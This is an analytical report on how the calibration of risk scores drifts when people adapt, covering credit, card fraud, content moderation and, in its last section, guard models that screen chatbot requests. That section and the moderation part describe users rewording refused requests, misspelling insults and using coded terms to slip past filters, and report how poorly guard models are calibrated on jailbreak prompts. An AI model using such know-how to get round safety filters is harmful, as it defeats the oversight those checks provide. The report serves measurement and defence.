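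The evidence for weaker screening is good but circumstantial. The researchers had no data on how much each lender sold, so they relied on a market-wide trend that coincided with many other changes. Default models have also failed in a period with almost no private securitisation, so weaker screening can't be the only reason they fail.

### What a recession does to the curve

Recessions cause defaults among people who have never thought about their credit scores. They lose their jobs, or their homes become worth less than their loans. The earlier two-band example, with 1,000 items scored 0.2 and 250 scored 0.8, shows how this differs from gaming. Suppose a recession doubles the odds of default at every score.

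| Change | True rate, 0.2 band | True rate, 0.8 band | Mean score | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| Recession | 33.3% | 88.9% | 32% | 44.4% |
| Gaming by 100 harmful items from the upper band | 27.3% | 66.7% | 27.2% | 32% |

A scorer that sees outcomes in both bands can easily tell the recession from gaming. The recession raises the default rate in both bands without changing the scores, while gaming lowers the scores and reduces the default rate in the upper band. But a lender that rejects everyone in the upper band sees outcomes only in the lower band, where either cause makes the scores look too low.

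Real recessions are also uneven. If a large employer closes and most of the people who lose their jobs had good credit records, defaults rise most in the low-risk bands and the curve flattens, much as it does under gaming. A new product can have a similar effect. A lender that begins selling loans through phone shops may attract customers with short credit histories, whose clean files are weak evidence of how they will repay.

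The mortgage data include both drift from adaptation and ordinary drift. August 2007 was the first month when national house prices were lower than two years earlier, so falling prices can't explain the extra defaults on loans made in 2004 or before, but they do explain a good part of the extra defaults on later loans. Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. Adding it cut the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans.

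So house prices account for about 40% of the error in the first case and 60% in the second. The rest is not necessarily due to lenders' behaviour, because state averages miss local collapses in price and the model had no measure of unemployment. The comparison by documentation helps control for local conditions, since the two kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same postal districts, but it still assumes that a local slump hits both kinds of borrower equally hard.

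### Tests for adaptation

Bunching of scores on the favourable side of a cut-off is a useful sign that people are adapting, because there is no reason to expect a recession to cause bunching at an arbitrary number. Checking for it doesn't require outcome data. The test works poorly when people don't know where the cut-off is, can't control their score precisely, or gain from every small improvement.

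Bunching can also occur without gaming. The subprime loans clustered at 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the house's value, which may reflect only a preference for round numbers. Even when people have clearly acted to get under a cut-off, they may have lowered their actual risk rather than gamed the score, so the scorer still needs to compare their outcomes with those of people with nearby scores.

The number of extra applicants just below a cut-off is a poor guide to how much calibration has worsened. Suppose a lender expects 500 applicants in that band, with a true risk of 5%, and gets 650. If the extra 150 have a true risk of 8%, the band's default rate rises only to 5.7%.

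Comparing behaviour before and after a rule is disclosed tests whether people change what they do when they learn it. The Colombian case is persuasive because the manipulation followed the release of the rule to the officials who could exploit it. However, if a scorer changes the model or the benefits at the same time as it publishes the rule, the comparison mixes the effects. A comparison group that didn't learn the rule helps to separate them.

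The "before" data may also be contaminated, because people can adapt as soon as they know that someone is collecting data. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues of car insurers that monitor drivers temporarily to set prices. Drivers behaved differently while they were monitored, which made the insurers' predictions worse. If an insurer later disclosed its pricing formula, drivers' behavior might change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that drivers don't adapt.

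Randomly assigning people to rules removes most of these problems. A recession or a public holiday affects everyone, whichever rule they face, so differences between the groups must come from the rules or from chance. The Kenyan experiment is therefore better evidence of adaptation than the mortgage study, even though its stakes were much smaller.

A randomised trial can still understate how much people would adapt after a full launch. A rule that applies to a few hundred people for a week won't create an industry of advisers and sellers, as piggybacking did. Participants may also share what they learn, which blurs the difference between groups. Trials also need to be large. The Kenyan comparison of disclosed income rules had only 90 person-weeks under one rule and 74 under the other, too few to detect a 5% gain.

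The remaining test compares features that are easy to change with features that are hard to change. A later appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists estimates of this difficulty for dozens of phone behaviours. Sending one more text is rated 0.03 on their scale, while getting one more person to text you is rated 6.04. If a lender rewards both, and borrowers start sending more texts but no more people text them, gaming is a plausible explanation, because a new job or a wider circle of friends would probably change both.

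The lender has to know how hard each behaviour is to change, though, and that is difficult to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The difficulty implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difficulty estimated from the experiment. Changing one behaviour can also change another. Participants paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Behaviours that are easy to change shift for reasons other than gaming the score too, as when people switch from texts to another messaging app.

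A change in a costly feature doesn't rule out a response to the score either. Kühne and colleagues give the example of drivers who fit more safety equipment to their cars to get a lower premium. These drivers responded to the insurer's formula by improving rather than by gaming it.

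## What has been measured in deployed fraud scores?

Fraudsters have reason to adapt to a score because a blocked payment earns them nothing and they can often try again within minutes. Researchers have measured how well fraud models rank payments over time. They have published far less on whether the scores stay accurate as probabilities, and very little that separates adaptation by fraudsters from other causes of drift.

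### Why fraud teams want probabilities

The 4.8% blocking threshold worked out earlier assumed that every missed fraud costs 100, but payments vary in size. If a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, A, and a wrongly blocked customer still costs 5, blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{5}{A+5}$$

The threshold is 20% for a payment of 20 and 0.5% for a payment of 1,000. A team whose scores rank well but are wrong as probabilities can't fix this by searching past data for a single threshold, because the right threshold depends on the payment amount.

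Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities*, used data from a large European card processor to test a rule that picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Calibrating the probabilities before applying the rule reduced fraud losses, and the processor began building the method into its system. *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, which also used European card data, reports cost improvements of up to 23% over existing methods. These results don't show how long the probabilities stay accurate.

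Fraud scores are hard to keep calibrated because fraud is rare and its rate changes. Stripe's *How we built it*, an account of the payment company's fraud system, puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments. A merchant that handles a million payments a month might have 2,000 that score about 4%. If the score is calibrated, about 80 of those 2,000 will be fraudulent, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 63 to 97, or 3.1% to 4.9%. The merchant would need several months of data to tell a risk of 4% from one of 4.5%, and the risk may change in the meantime.

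Stucchio, in a post on classifiers and changing base rates, gives the formula for the calibration curve when only the base rate α changes:

$$P(Y=1 \mid z) = \frac{\alpha f_1(z)}{\alpha f_1(z) + (1-\alpha) f_0(z)}$$

Here f₁(z) and f₀(z) describe how often fraudulent and honest payments get the score z. AUROC depends only on f₁ and f₀, so it stays the same when α changes, even though the whole calibration curve shifts. A team that monitors only ranking would miss this shift.

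In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com describe the problem. Recalibration fits the scores to held-out past data, but the team needs them to fit the latest payments, by which time the fraud rate and the fraudsters' methods may both have changed. They list as an open problem whether there is a limit to how bad calibration can get when fraudsters adapt.

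### Scores that start out wrong

Many fraud models need a correction before any drift begins. Some classifiers learn better from balanced data, so teams often delete most of the honest transactions before training, a practice called undersampling. The model then learns from a world in which fraud is common. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, work out the effect. If p is the true probability of fraud and β is the chance that an honest transaction stays in the training data, a model that learns perfectly from the reduced data outputs

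$$p_s = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}$$

and solving for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\beta p_s}{\beta p_s - p_s + 1}$$

The correction multiplies the odds of fraud by β, so it shifts every logit by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. The correction can be very large. A widely used set of European card transactions has 492 frauds among 284,807, according to the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery. Balancing the two classes means keeping about 1 honest transaction in 578, so β is 0.00173.

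| Score after balancing | True probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 96.7% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 14.6% |

Someone who took the raw scores at face value and applied the 4.8% threshold would block a great many honest customers.

Undersampling can still improve ranking. In a simulation with 5% positives, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues balanced the classes and compared the model's ranking with the true one. Over the region where their theory predicted a benefit, which held 89% of the test points, the rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.75. Undersampling can therefore improve ranking while worsening calibration. For a team that decides by expected cost, the worse calibration may matter more than the better ranking. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues got significantly better results from the full data than from undersampled data.

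Teams also have to update the correction whenever they retrain. Suppose a team rebalances its classes each time, while the fraud rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. A raw score of 90% corresponded to a risk of 0.9% before retraining and corresponds to 1.8% afterward, because of the rebalancing. Using the new β fixes this, but only up to the date of the training data. If fraud doubles again the following week, β will not reflect the increase.

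Teams often use Platt scaling instead of the exact formula to correct scores after undersampling. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that this can fail. Platt scaling may be suitable if it would have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend fitting a flexible curve to the model's logits instead of a straight line. A team that finds its scores miscalibrated a few months later should therefore rule out a poor initial correction before attributing the miscalibration to fraudsters adapting.

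### The Mercado Libre study

The study most directly relevant to calibration for fraud decisions is by Luzio and colleagues at Mercado Libre, who aimed to separate the business rule from the model.

The researchers used the Bank Account Fraud suite, which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Turning the Tables*. Each of its six datasets has a million synthetic applications to open a bank account, spread over eight months. To generate them, staff at the fraud-detection company Feedzai added noise to a real bank's records, trained a generative model on the noisy records and sampled from it, matching the bank's number of applications and fraud rate for each month. Models are usually trained on the first six months and tested on the last two.

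Luzio and colleagues trained two tree-based models (CatBoost and LightGBM) and a neural network on repeated resamples of the training data. They compared uncalibrated scores with four recalibration methods: Platt scaling, isotonic regression, temperature scaling and beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling. They set a threshold on the first resample to catch 95% of fraud in the validation data, then kept it for all later models.

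The paper doesn't report calibration error on any data, including later data. It reports two other measures. The first is the share of fraud caught when the model wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, which depends only on how the scores rank applicants. (The paper calls this 5% a false negative rate, but a 5% false negative rate would fix the share caught at 95%.) The second is precision, the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent. Comparing this observed fraud rate with the average score of the flagged applications would give a rough check on calibration, but the paper doesn't give those averages.

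The study measures a large loss of ranking accuracy under simulated adaptation. In two of the datasets, Jesus and colleagues added a pair of columns that help identify fraud among one age group. The columns stay useful throughout Variant III but stop being useful after six months in Variant V, as if fraudsters had learned to avoid leaving those clues.

| CatBoost scores | Fraud caught, Variant III | Fraud caught, Variant V |
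|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 69.2% | 32.3% |
| Platt scaling | 69.2% | 32.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 69.2% | 32.3% |
| Beta calibration | 70.0% | 33.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 71.7% | 35.0% |

Platt and temperature scaling don't change the share of fraud caught, as expected, because they keep the order of the scores. Luzio and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression and beta calibration stand out when the data shift, but these gains are weak evidence for that. Isotonic regression can't reorder applications, but it gives many of them the same score. There may then be no cut-off that flags exactly 5% of honest applicants, and a slightly looser cut-off catches more fraud. For the neural network, even temperature scaling appears to raise the share caught on Variant V from 29.6% to 32.0%. Dividing every logit by the same number can't change that share, so something else in the procedure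 must differ between the two rows.

Calibration probably suffers in Variant V as well, because the model still gives weight to features that no longer predict fraud. The earlier example with bell-curve logits gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the added columns supplied half the separation between fraudulent and honest applications in the affected age group, and the spread of the scores stayed the same, the calibration slope for that group would fall from 1 to 0.5. The suite is public and labelled by month, so anyone could check this with a few lines of code.

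Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, ran a similar test on more than 500,000 real applications from a large bank. They again simulated the adaptation with two added features. The models relied so heavily on these features that they failed to learn some useful patterns in the others. Like the earlier test, this one measured ranking and fairness between groups but not calibration.

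### Real data in time order

Most public fraud data can't show drift over months. The European card data cover two days, and their features are mathematical combinations of the original ones, so outsiders can't tell which customer habits they represent. *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) uses these data to study the bias that undersampling introduces, for which two days are enough.

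The IEEE-CIS set of online transactions is a better test of how scores perform over time. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained on the earliest 60% and divided the rest into four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. A supervised model (one trained on known frauds) showed no significant loss of AUROC in any window. Ozechi didn't measure calibration, but we can roughly estimate its drift from the fraud rates. The last column below assumes that the score was calibrated in the first window and that only the base rate changed afterwards.

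| Later window | Fraud rate | Change in AUROC since training | True risk at a score of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32% | +0.027 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.49% | +0.013 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 3.13% | −0.004 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 3.75% | +0.009 | 8.7% |

Ozechi concludes that the link between features and fraud was stable. If so, the fraud rate moved because the mix of transactions changed, and a very good model would have stayed calibrated. But the tests could easily miss the kind of drift in the last column. One test used AUROC, which doesn't respond to a uniform change in the odds of fraud. The other measured whether a classifier could better guess which period a transaction came from if it knew whether the transaction was fraudulent. With fraud below 5% of transactions, knowing this could barely help even if the odds of fraud had fallen by a quarter.

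Ranking did get worse in a second kind of model, an isolation forest, which learns without fraud labels and scores how unusual a transaction is. Between the first and last windows, its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at different levels of fraud caught, fell by 46%. That measure also depends on the fraud rate, but the fraud rate fell by only 13%. Calibration doesn't apply to this model's scores because they aren't probabilities of fraud.

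Two studies of transaction networks measure calibration. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) computes expected calibration error and Brier scores for Bitcoin fraud models before and after temperature scaling. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) uses calibration curves and Brier scores on a later test period. Such measures can show that a score is wrong on later data, but they can't identify the cause.

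Credit-risk models can lose calibration without getting worse at ranking cases. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that three models ranked later cases slightly better than earlier ones but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7% to 8% on the later cases. Recalibration removed 64% to 93% of that error.

### What firms say about decay

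Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reports that Stripe moved to training and evaluating new models daily because fraud changes quickly. According to Stripe's documentation, it retrains its custom models as a merchant's products, customers and fraud patterns change. Daily training shows that Stripe expects its models to go out of date, but not how quickly this happens or whether ranking or calibration deteriorates first.

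In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) examine online purchases at two of Microsoft's business partners. A fixed model ranked transactions less accurately when they came from outside its training period. To correct this, they gave the model recent fraud rates for each product, email domain, billing country and device type, measured over the previous four and eight weeks and updated daily. When a product's four-week rate rises above its eight-week rate, fraudsters have probably begun to target it.

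With 0.5% of honest transactions wrongly flagged, the new features raised the share of fraud caught by 2.2% for one partner and 12.3% for the other, in relative terms. The main comparison split transactions at random, so the test data came from the same weeks as the training data. The result shows that recent fraud rates are useful inputs, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would cope with new attacks. Recent rates might also help calibration, because they let the scores rise and fall with fraud, but Mao and colleagues report only how well the scores rank transactions.

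None of these studies from Microsoft, Feedzai and Mercado Libre publishes a calibration curve for a deployed score over successive months. Firms may well keep such curves privately, so the lack of published curves doesn't show that the scores are poor. What clients ask for may be one reason for the gap. Jesus and colleagues say that clients typically ask for the share of fraud caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, and a vendor can meet that target with scores that are badly wrong as probabilities.

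### Did the fraudsters adapt?

Even a full set of monthly curves would leave the cause of drift uncertain. Tax and colleagues distinguish drift that fraudsters cause by trying to evade detection from drift among genuine customers, such as seasonal shopping or changes brought by COVID-19. Another source of drift is an "upstream" model, which acts earlier in the customer's visit. Suppose a new login check stops half of all fraudsters, regardless of what their payments would have looked like. The odds of fraud at every payment score halve, so a score of 10% now corresponds to a risk of 5.3%. The payment model's scores are now too high, even though no fraudster has learned anything about that model.

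The speed of drift is an unreliable clue to its cause. Tax and colleagues expect adaptation to be gradual, as fraudsters repeat what works and abandon what fails, while a software release changes the data all at once. But firms often release changes to a few users first, which makes the resulting drift gradual. Adaptation can also be sudden. Mao and colleagues describe fraudsters who find a loophole and place a huge volume of orders within a short time. Fraudsters also retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them, so a pattern can disappear and return.

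Studies of live systems tend not to separate fraudsters' adaptation from other causes of drift. *ARMS* (2020), which tested a system for managing fraud rules on six months of data from two online merchants, attributes drift to the "adversarial setting and other factors". The simulations by Jesus, Pombal and their colleagues isolate adaptation, but only because the researchers set the fraudsters' behavior in advance. Tax and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was limited insight into how fraudsters respond to detection, and none of the later studies described here measures that response directly.

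AI tools could speed up adaptation by making it easier. In the linear model described earlier, halving the cost of changing features doubles how far agents move. A program that writes plausible applications, or tries thousands of small variations on a payment, would lower that cost. We can't tell from the datasets above whether this has happened, because they don't record what tools fraudsters used. A rise in fraud after such tools spread wouldn't be enough to establish it either, since the tools could also attract new fraudsters, which would raise the base rate even if no existing fraudster had adapted.

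## What has been measured in content moderation scores?

Outside researchers have measured calibration more directly in moderation than in fraud, largely because of Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Since 2017, it has given each comment submitted to it a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Researchers could therefore score public comments, ask people to label the same comments and plot a calibration curve. Two studies that did this found the scores far too high. One also found that the curve shifted because Jigsaw had changed its model, not because of anything users did.

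### What a Perspective score meant

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) tested Jigsaw's toxicity scores on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. The researchers drew 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of scores, 1,000 in all, and five trained annotators labelled each tweet.

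Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.899. But a score of about 0.7 meant only about a 0.2 probability of toxicity. Recalibrating on 80% of the tweets cut the Brier score on the other 20% from 0.25 to 0.06. High scores were much more common in this sample than among ordinary tweets, so the gain on ordinary tweets could be quite different.

Part of the gap may come from how Jigsaw scaled the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments that was half toxic, so the correction for undersampled fraud data applies here. If 10% of real comments are toxic, the odds of toxicity at each score are a ninth of what they would be in a balanced set, and a comment scored 0.7 has about a 21% chance of being toxic. That is close to the observed figure, though the 10% is an assumption.

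The true rate is also harder to determine than in fraud. One annotator labeled 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, and another labeled 103. Vidgen and colleagues used the majority vote, but a platform that hired stricter annotators would get a different calibration curve from the same model and tweets.

### The break in May 2022

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) studied comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They sampled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and crowd workers labelled them that November. The calibration curves for all three platforms lay entirely below the diagonal, which means the scores overstated the probability that a comment was toxic. Fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic. At that score, YouTube comments were more likely to be toxic than Reddit or Twitter/X comments, so a single correction wouldn't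 have suited all three platforms.

In May 2022, Perspective began to return much lower scores for many comments. Wu and Resnick redrew their calibration curves using the new scores for the same labelled comments. The curves rose but stayed below the diagonal, so the scores were less inflated than before but still too high. Users can't have caused this shift, because the comments and labels hadn't changed. A site that blocked comments above a fixed score would have started letting more toxic ones through, and one that watched only its average score might have concluded that its users had become more polite.

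Wu and Resnick estimated that 7.75% of comments in 2022 were toxic on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 12.93% on YouTube. They used equal numbers of comments per story from each platform, so that a larger share of comments on controversial stories on one platform wouldn't distort the comparison. They labelled no comments from 2022, so the estimates depend on an assumption about what had stayed the same since August 2021, and the study couldn't have detected drift caused by users.

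### Two ways to carry calibration forward

Prevalence estimation means estimating the share of harmful items in a large collection. An analyst with old labels and new scores can assume that the calibration curve, P(Y = 1 | S), hasn't changed, and average the probabilities that the old curve gives for the new scores. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the distribution of scores within each class, P(S | Y), hasn't changed, and find the mix of the old toxic and non-toxic distributions that best fits the new scores. The estimate is then the toxic share of that mix.

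The first assumption suits a change in the mix of comments that leaves the risk at each score unchanged, and the second suits a pure change in base rate. Wu and Resnick simulated both situations, with a classifier that separated the classes well and one that separated them poorly.

| What stayed stable | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable distributions |
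|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

The wrong assumption causes a modest error with a strong classifier and makes the estimate useless with a weak one. The choice of assumption also affected the results for the real comments. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X looked more toxic than Reddit if the curve was assumed stable, and less toxic if the distributions were assumed stable. Wu and Resnick lean towards the stable curve because its estimates barely moved when Perspective changed. That is a reasonable argument about the update, but it doesn't test whether people had changed how they wrote since the comments were labelled.

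Gaming violates both assumptions. In the two-band example, 400 of 1,250 items are harmful. Half of the harmful items score 0.8, as do 5.9% of the harmless ones. After 100 harmful items move down, 12% of all items score 0.8. An analyst who assumes a stable curve gets

$$0.88 \times 0.2 + 0.12 \times 0.8 = 27.2\%$$

and one who assumes stable distributions solves

$$0.5\,\pi + 0.059\,(1-\pi) = 0.12, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \pi \approx 13.9\%$$

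The true share is still 32%. The failure doesn't depend on these numbers. Gaming lowers scores without changing the base rate, whereas under a stable, rising calibration curve, lower scores would mean a lower base rate. If the base rate and the score distribution within each class had stayed the same, the overall distribution of scores couldn't have changed. Only new labels can show which property held, and Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the later period.

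### Updates without version numbers

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a well-known set of prompts that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper's text gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.) They also rescored text written by 37 language models for a public benchmark, and one model rose from 35th to 23rd place for low toxicity on the same text. Nobody labelled the text again, so these results measure a shift in scores, not calibration.

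Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model silently, with no changelog and no way for users to stay on a fixed version. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. It also tried to limit the disruption. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw recalibrated its scores mainly so that 0.8 would remain a useful cut-off after each update.

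There can be good reasons to update a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first and fifth versions of the toxicity model, and the first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". But to anyone studying drift, an unannounced update looks like a change in users.

Regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, is a simple way to tell whether the model has changed. If those scores stay the same while calibration on new posts worsens, the cause lies in the posts or in how people label them.

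Perspective's users will lose even this check when the service ends. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still label those snippets and plot calibration curves. Sites whose rules depend on Perspective's scores will need a new model and new thresholds.

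Wikimedia was more open about updates to its scores for Wikipedia edits. *New models coming to ORES & notes* (2016) reports that one edit's probability of being damaging fell from 0.29 to 0.18 after a routine retraining on the same data. Every score came with a version number, and software could automatically look up suitable thresholds for the current version.

OpenAI warns developers that rules based on its moderation scores "may need recalibration over time" because it plans to keep upgrading the model. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the company described the scores as calibrated and promised more consistency across future models. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports only the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This measures how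 well the scores rank content, so developers have to check for themselves whether 80% of the content scored 0.8 is actually harmful.

Developers can request a dated version of the model, according to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page. Fixing the version rules out updates as a cause of drift, but it also gives people who want to evade the filter an unchanging model to adapt to.

### Estimating how much gets past the filter

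One reason platforms calibrate scores is to estimate how much violating content remains after automated removal. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that Facebook researchers built to do this. For some policies, only between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the remaining items are violations, and reviewers can label only about 1,000 items per policy per day, so a random sample might contain no violations.

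The simpler of their two methods sorts all items into K equal-width score bands, usually between 5 and 10. If reviewers label n items in a band and find v violations, the estimated rate for the band is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{v + 1/K}{n + 2/K}$$

The added fractions keep the estimate above zero. For example, if one of five bands has 10,000 labelled items and none are violations, its estimated rate is 2 in 100,000. The method then averages the bands' rates, weighting each by the band's share of all items. For rare violations, the network reports an upper bound that the true share has a 97.5% chance of falling below.

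The researchers tested this with real scores and simulated labels. For a policy that 3 in 10,000 items violated, the upper bound was reliable with about 20,000 labels. For another policy, which 26 in 10,000 items violated, it took 50,000 labels because risk varied much more across the score range. Only about 30,000 labels are available in a month.

This method keeps measuring calibration with recent labels instead of relying on an old curve, but it still reacts slowly. If the violation rate in a band jumps from 1 to 4 in 1,000 and reviewers label the same number of items each day, a 30-day average will be only 2 in 1,000 after ten days. Torabi and colleagues write that sharp rises usually mean someone has exploited a weakness. This is the closest thing to evidence of adaptation in the paper, and they don't publish how often it happens or how the calibration curve changes when it does. The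 curves they publish often dip at the highest scores because the network has already removed the worst items there.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, except small firms, to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An error rate measures how often decisions are wrong, which doesn't show whether the probability scores behind them are accurate. If 5% of a platform's automatic removals are mistakes, the scores for those posts are right on average only if they average 0.95, but the platform could report the same 5% if they averaged 0.80 or 0.99. A rate of mistaken removals also leaves out the extra harmful posts that get through when people game the score.

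### Old classifiers and new posts

A larger body of work tests whether abusive-language classifiers get worse on later posts. Most of it reports the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of abusive posts caught). F1 is calculated from decisions at a cut-off, so it measures accuracy and gives little information about calibration.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, used an unusually complete dataset of 256,173 comments sent to a German newspaper, including the 16,850 that moderators rejected. They trained one classifier on comments from before the test period and another on an equal number spread over the whole period. On comments from November 2019 to June 2020, the first had an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632. The gap was wider in March 2020, at 0.525 against 0.642, when many comments contained words absent from the first classifier's training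 data because people were discussing COVID-19, not because they were trying to evade a filter.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) reports that F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when a classifier trained on one four-month block of data scored a later one. It attributes the decline in its datasets mostly to changes of topic, though it didn't examine other changes in language.

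Some apparent decay in performance may come from a change in the base rate. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while Perspective's fluctuated with no clear trend. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its results imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, that change alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63. Most of the decline could therefore come from the smaller share of hateful posts rather than from higher error rates.

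The base rate affects calibration too. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) artificially changed the class proportions in five text datasets, one of them hate speech. In four of the five datasets, the strongest shift increased calibration error for every system tested. This isolates one cause of drift, but because the shift was artificial, it doesn't show how much calibration deteriorates on a real platform.

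### Disguised words and live warnings

Disguising a word is the most obvious way to game a moderation score. Vidgen and colleagues cite experiments in which small spelling changes fooled classifiers but left the abuse plain to human readers. *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes earlier work in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered Perspective's scores. These tests show that the tricks work, but they don't measure how many people use them.

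Unfamiliar words can change a classifier's decision even when nobody means to evade it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. Perspective changed its label for 2.9% of the sentences and GPT-4o for 9.4%. A rise in missed abuse after a new slang term spreads is therefore weak evidence of deliberate evasion, because people may have adopted the term for ordinary reasons.

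Some moderation software prompts writers to adapt to their scores. The comment system Coral can warn writers that their comment has exceeded a toxicity threshold and let them edit it. If the new version scores below the threshold, Coral publishes it as normal. A plugin for the forum software Discourse gives a similar warning. Writers can bring a comment below the threshold by deleting an insult or merely by misspelling it. A site that kept the original drafts could have people label the comments before and after editing, then count how many of the edited ones were still toxic. None of the studies above reports such a count.

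## Do safety scores around language models hold up when users adapt?

A chatbot user whose request is refused can reword it and try again, much as a writer on a Coral site can edit a comment. Guard models, which score requests and replies for harm, are often badly calibrated on requests designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. But this evidence comes from fixed collections of attacks, and there seems to be no published record of how a deployed guard model's calibration changes as its users adapt.

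### How far guard models are from calibration

A guard model's harm score depends only on how far its logit for "unsafe" exceeds its logit for "safe". A gap of 0 gives a score of 50%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Training teaches the model which word to choose but doesn't teach it how large the gap should be.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for chatbots' responses (MD-Judge). Most of the models were overconfident, often assigning more than 90% confidence to verdicts that were wrong much more than 10% of the time.

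On prompts written to defeat safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to this version of ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21.5 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than the model's confidence implied.

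Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on responses from Koala. Each group had only about 60 responses spread over 15 score bands, so chance accounts for some of the difference. Still, if a company replaces its chatbot, its guard model's calibration may drift even though its users behave as before.

### What recalibration repaired

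Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Besides temperature scaling, they tried contextual calibration. This method measures the gap between the two logits on a blank input, on the theory that this gap reflects the model's built-in leaning, and corrects every score for it. If the two corrected probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the correction is equivalent to subtracting the blank input's gap from the gap for each prompt. The table shows the ECE on the adversarial prompts.

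| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
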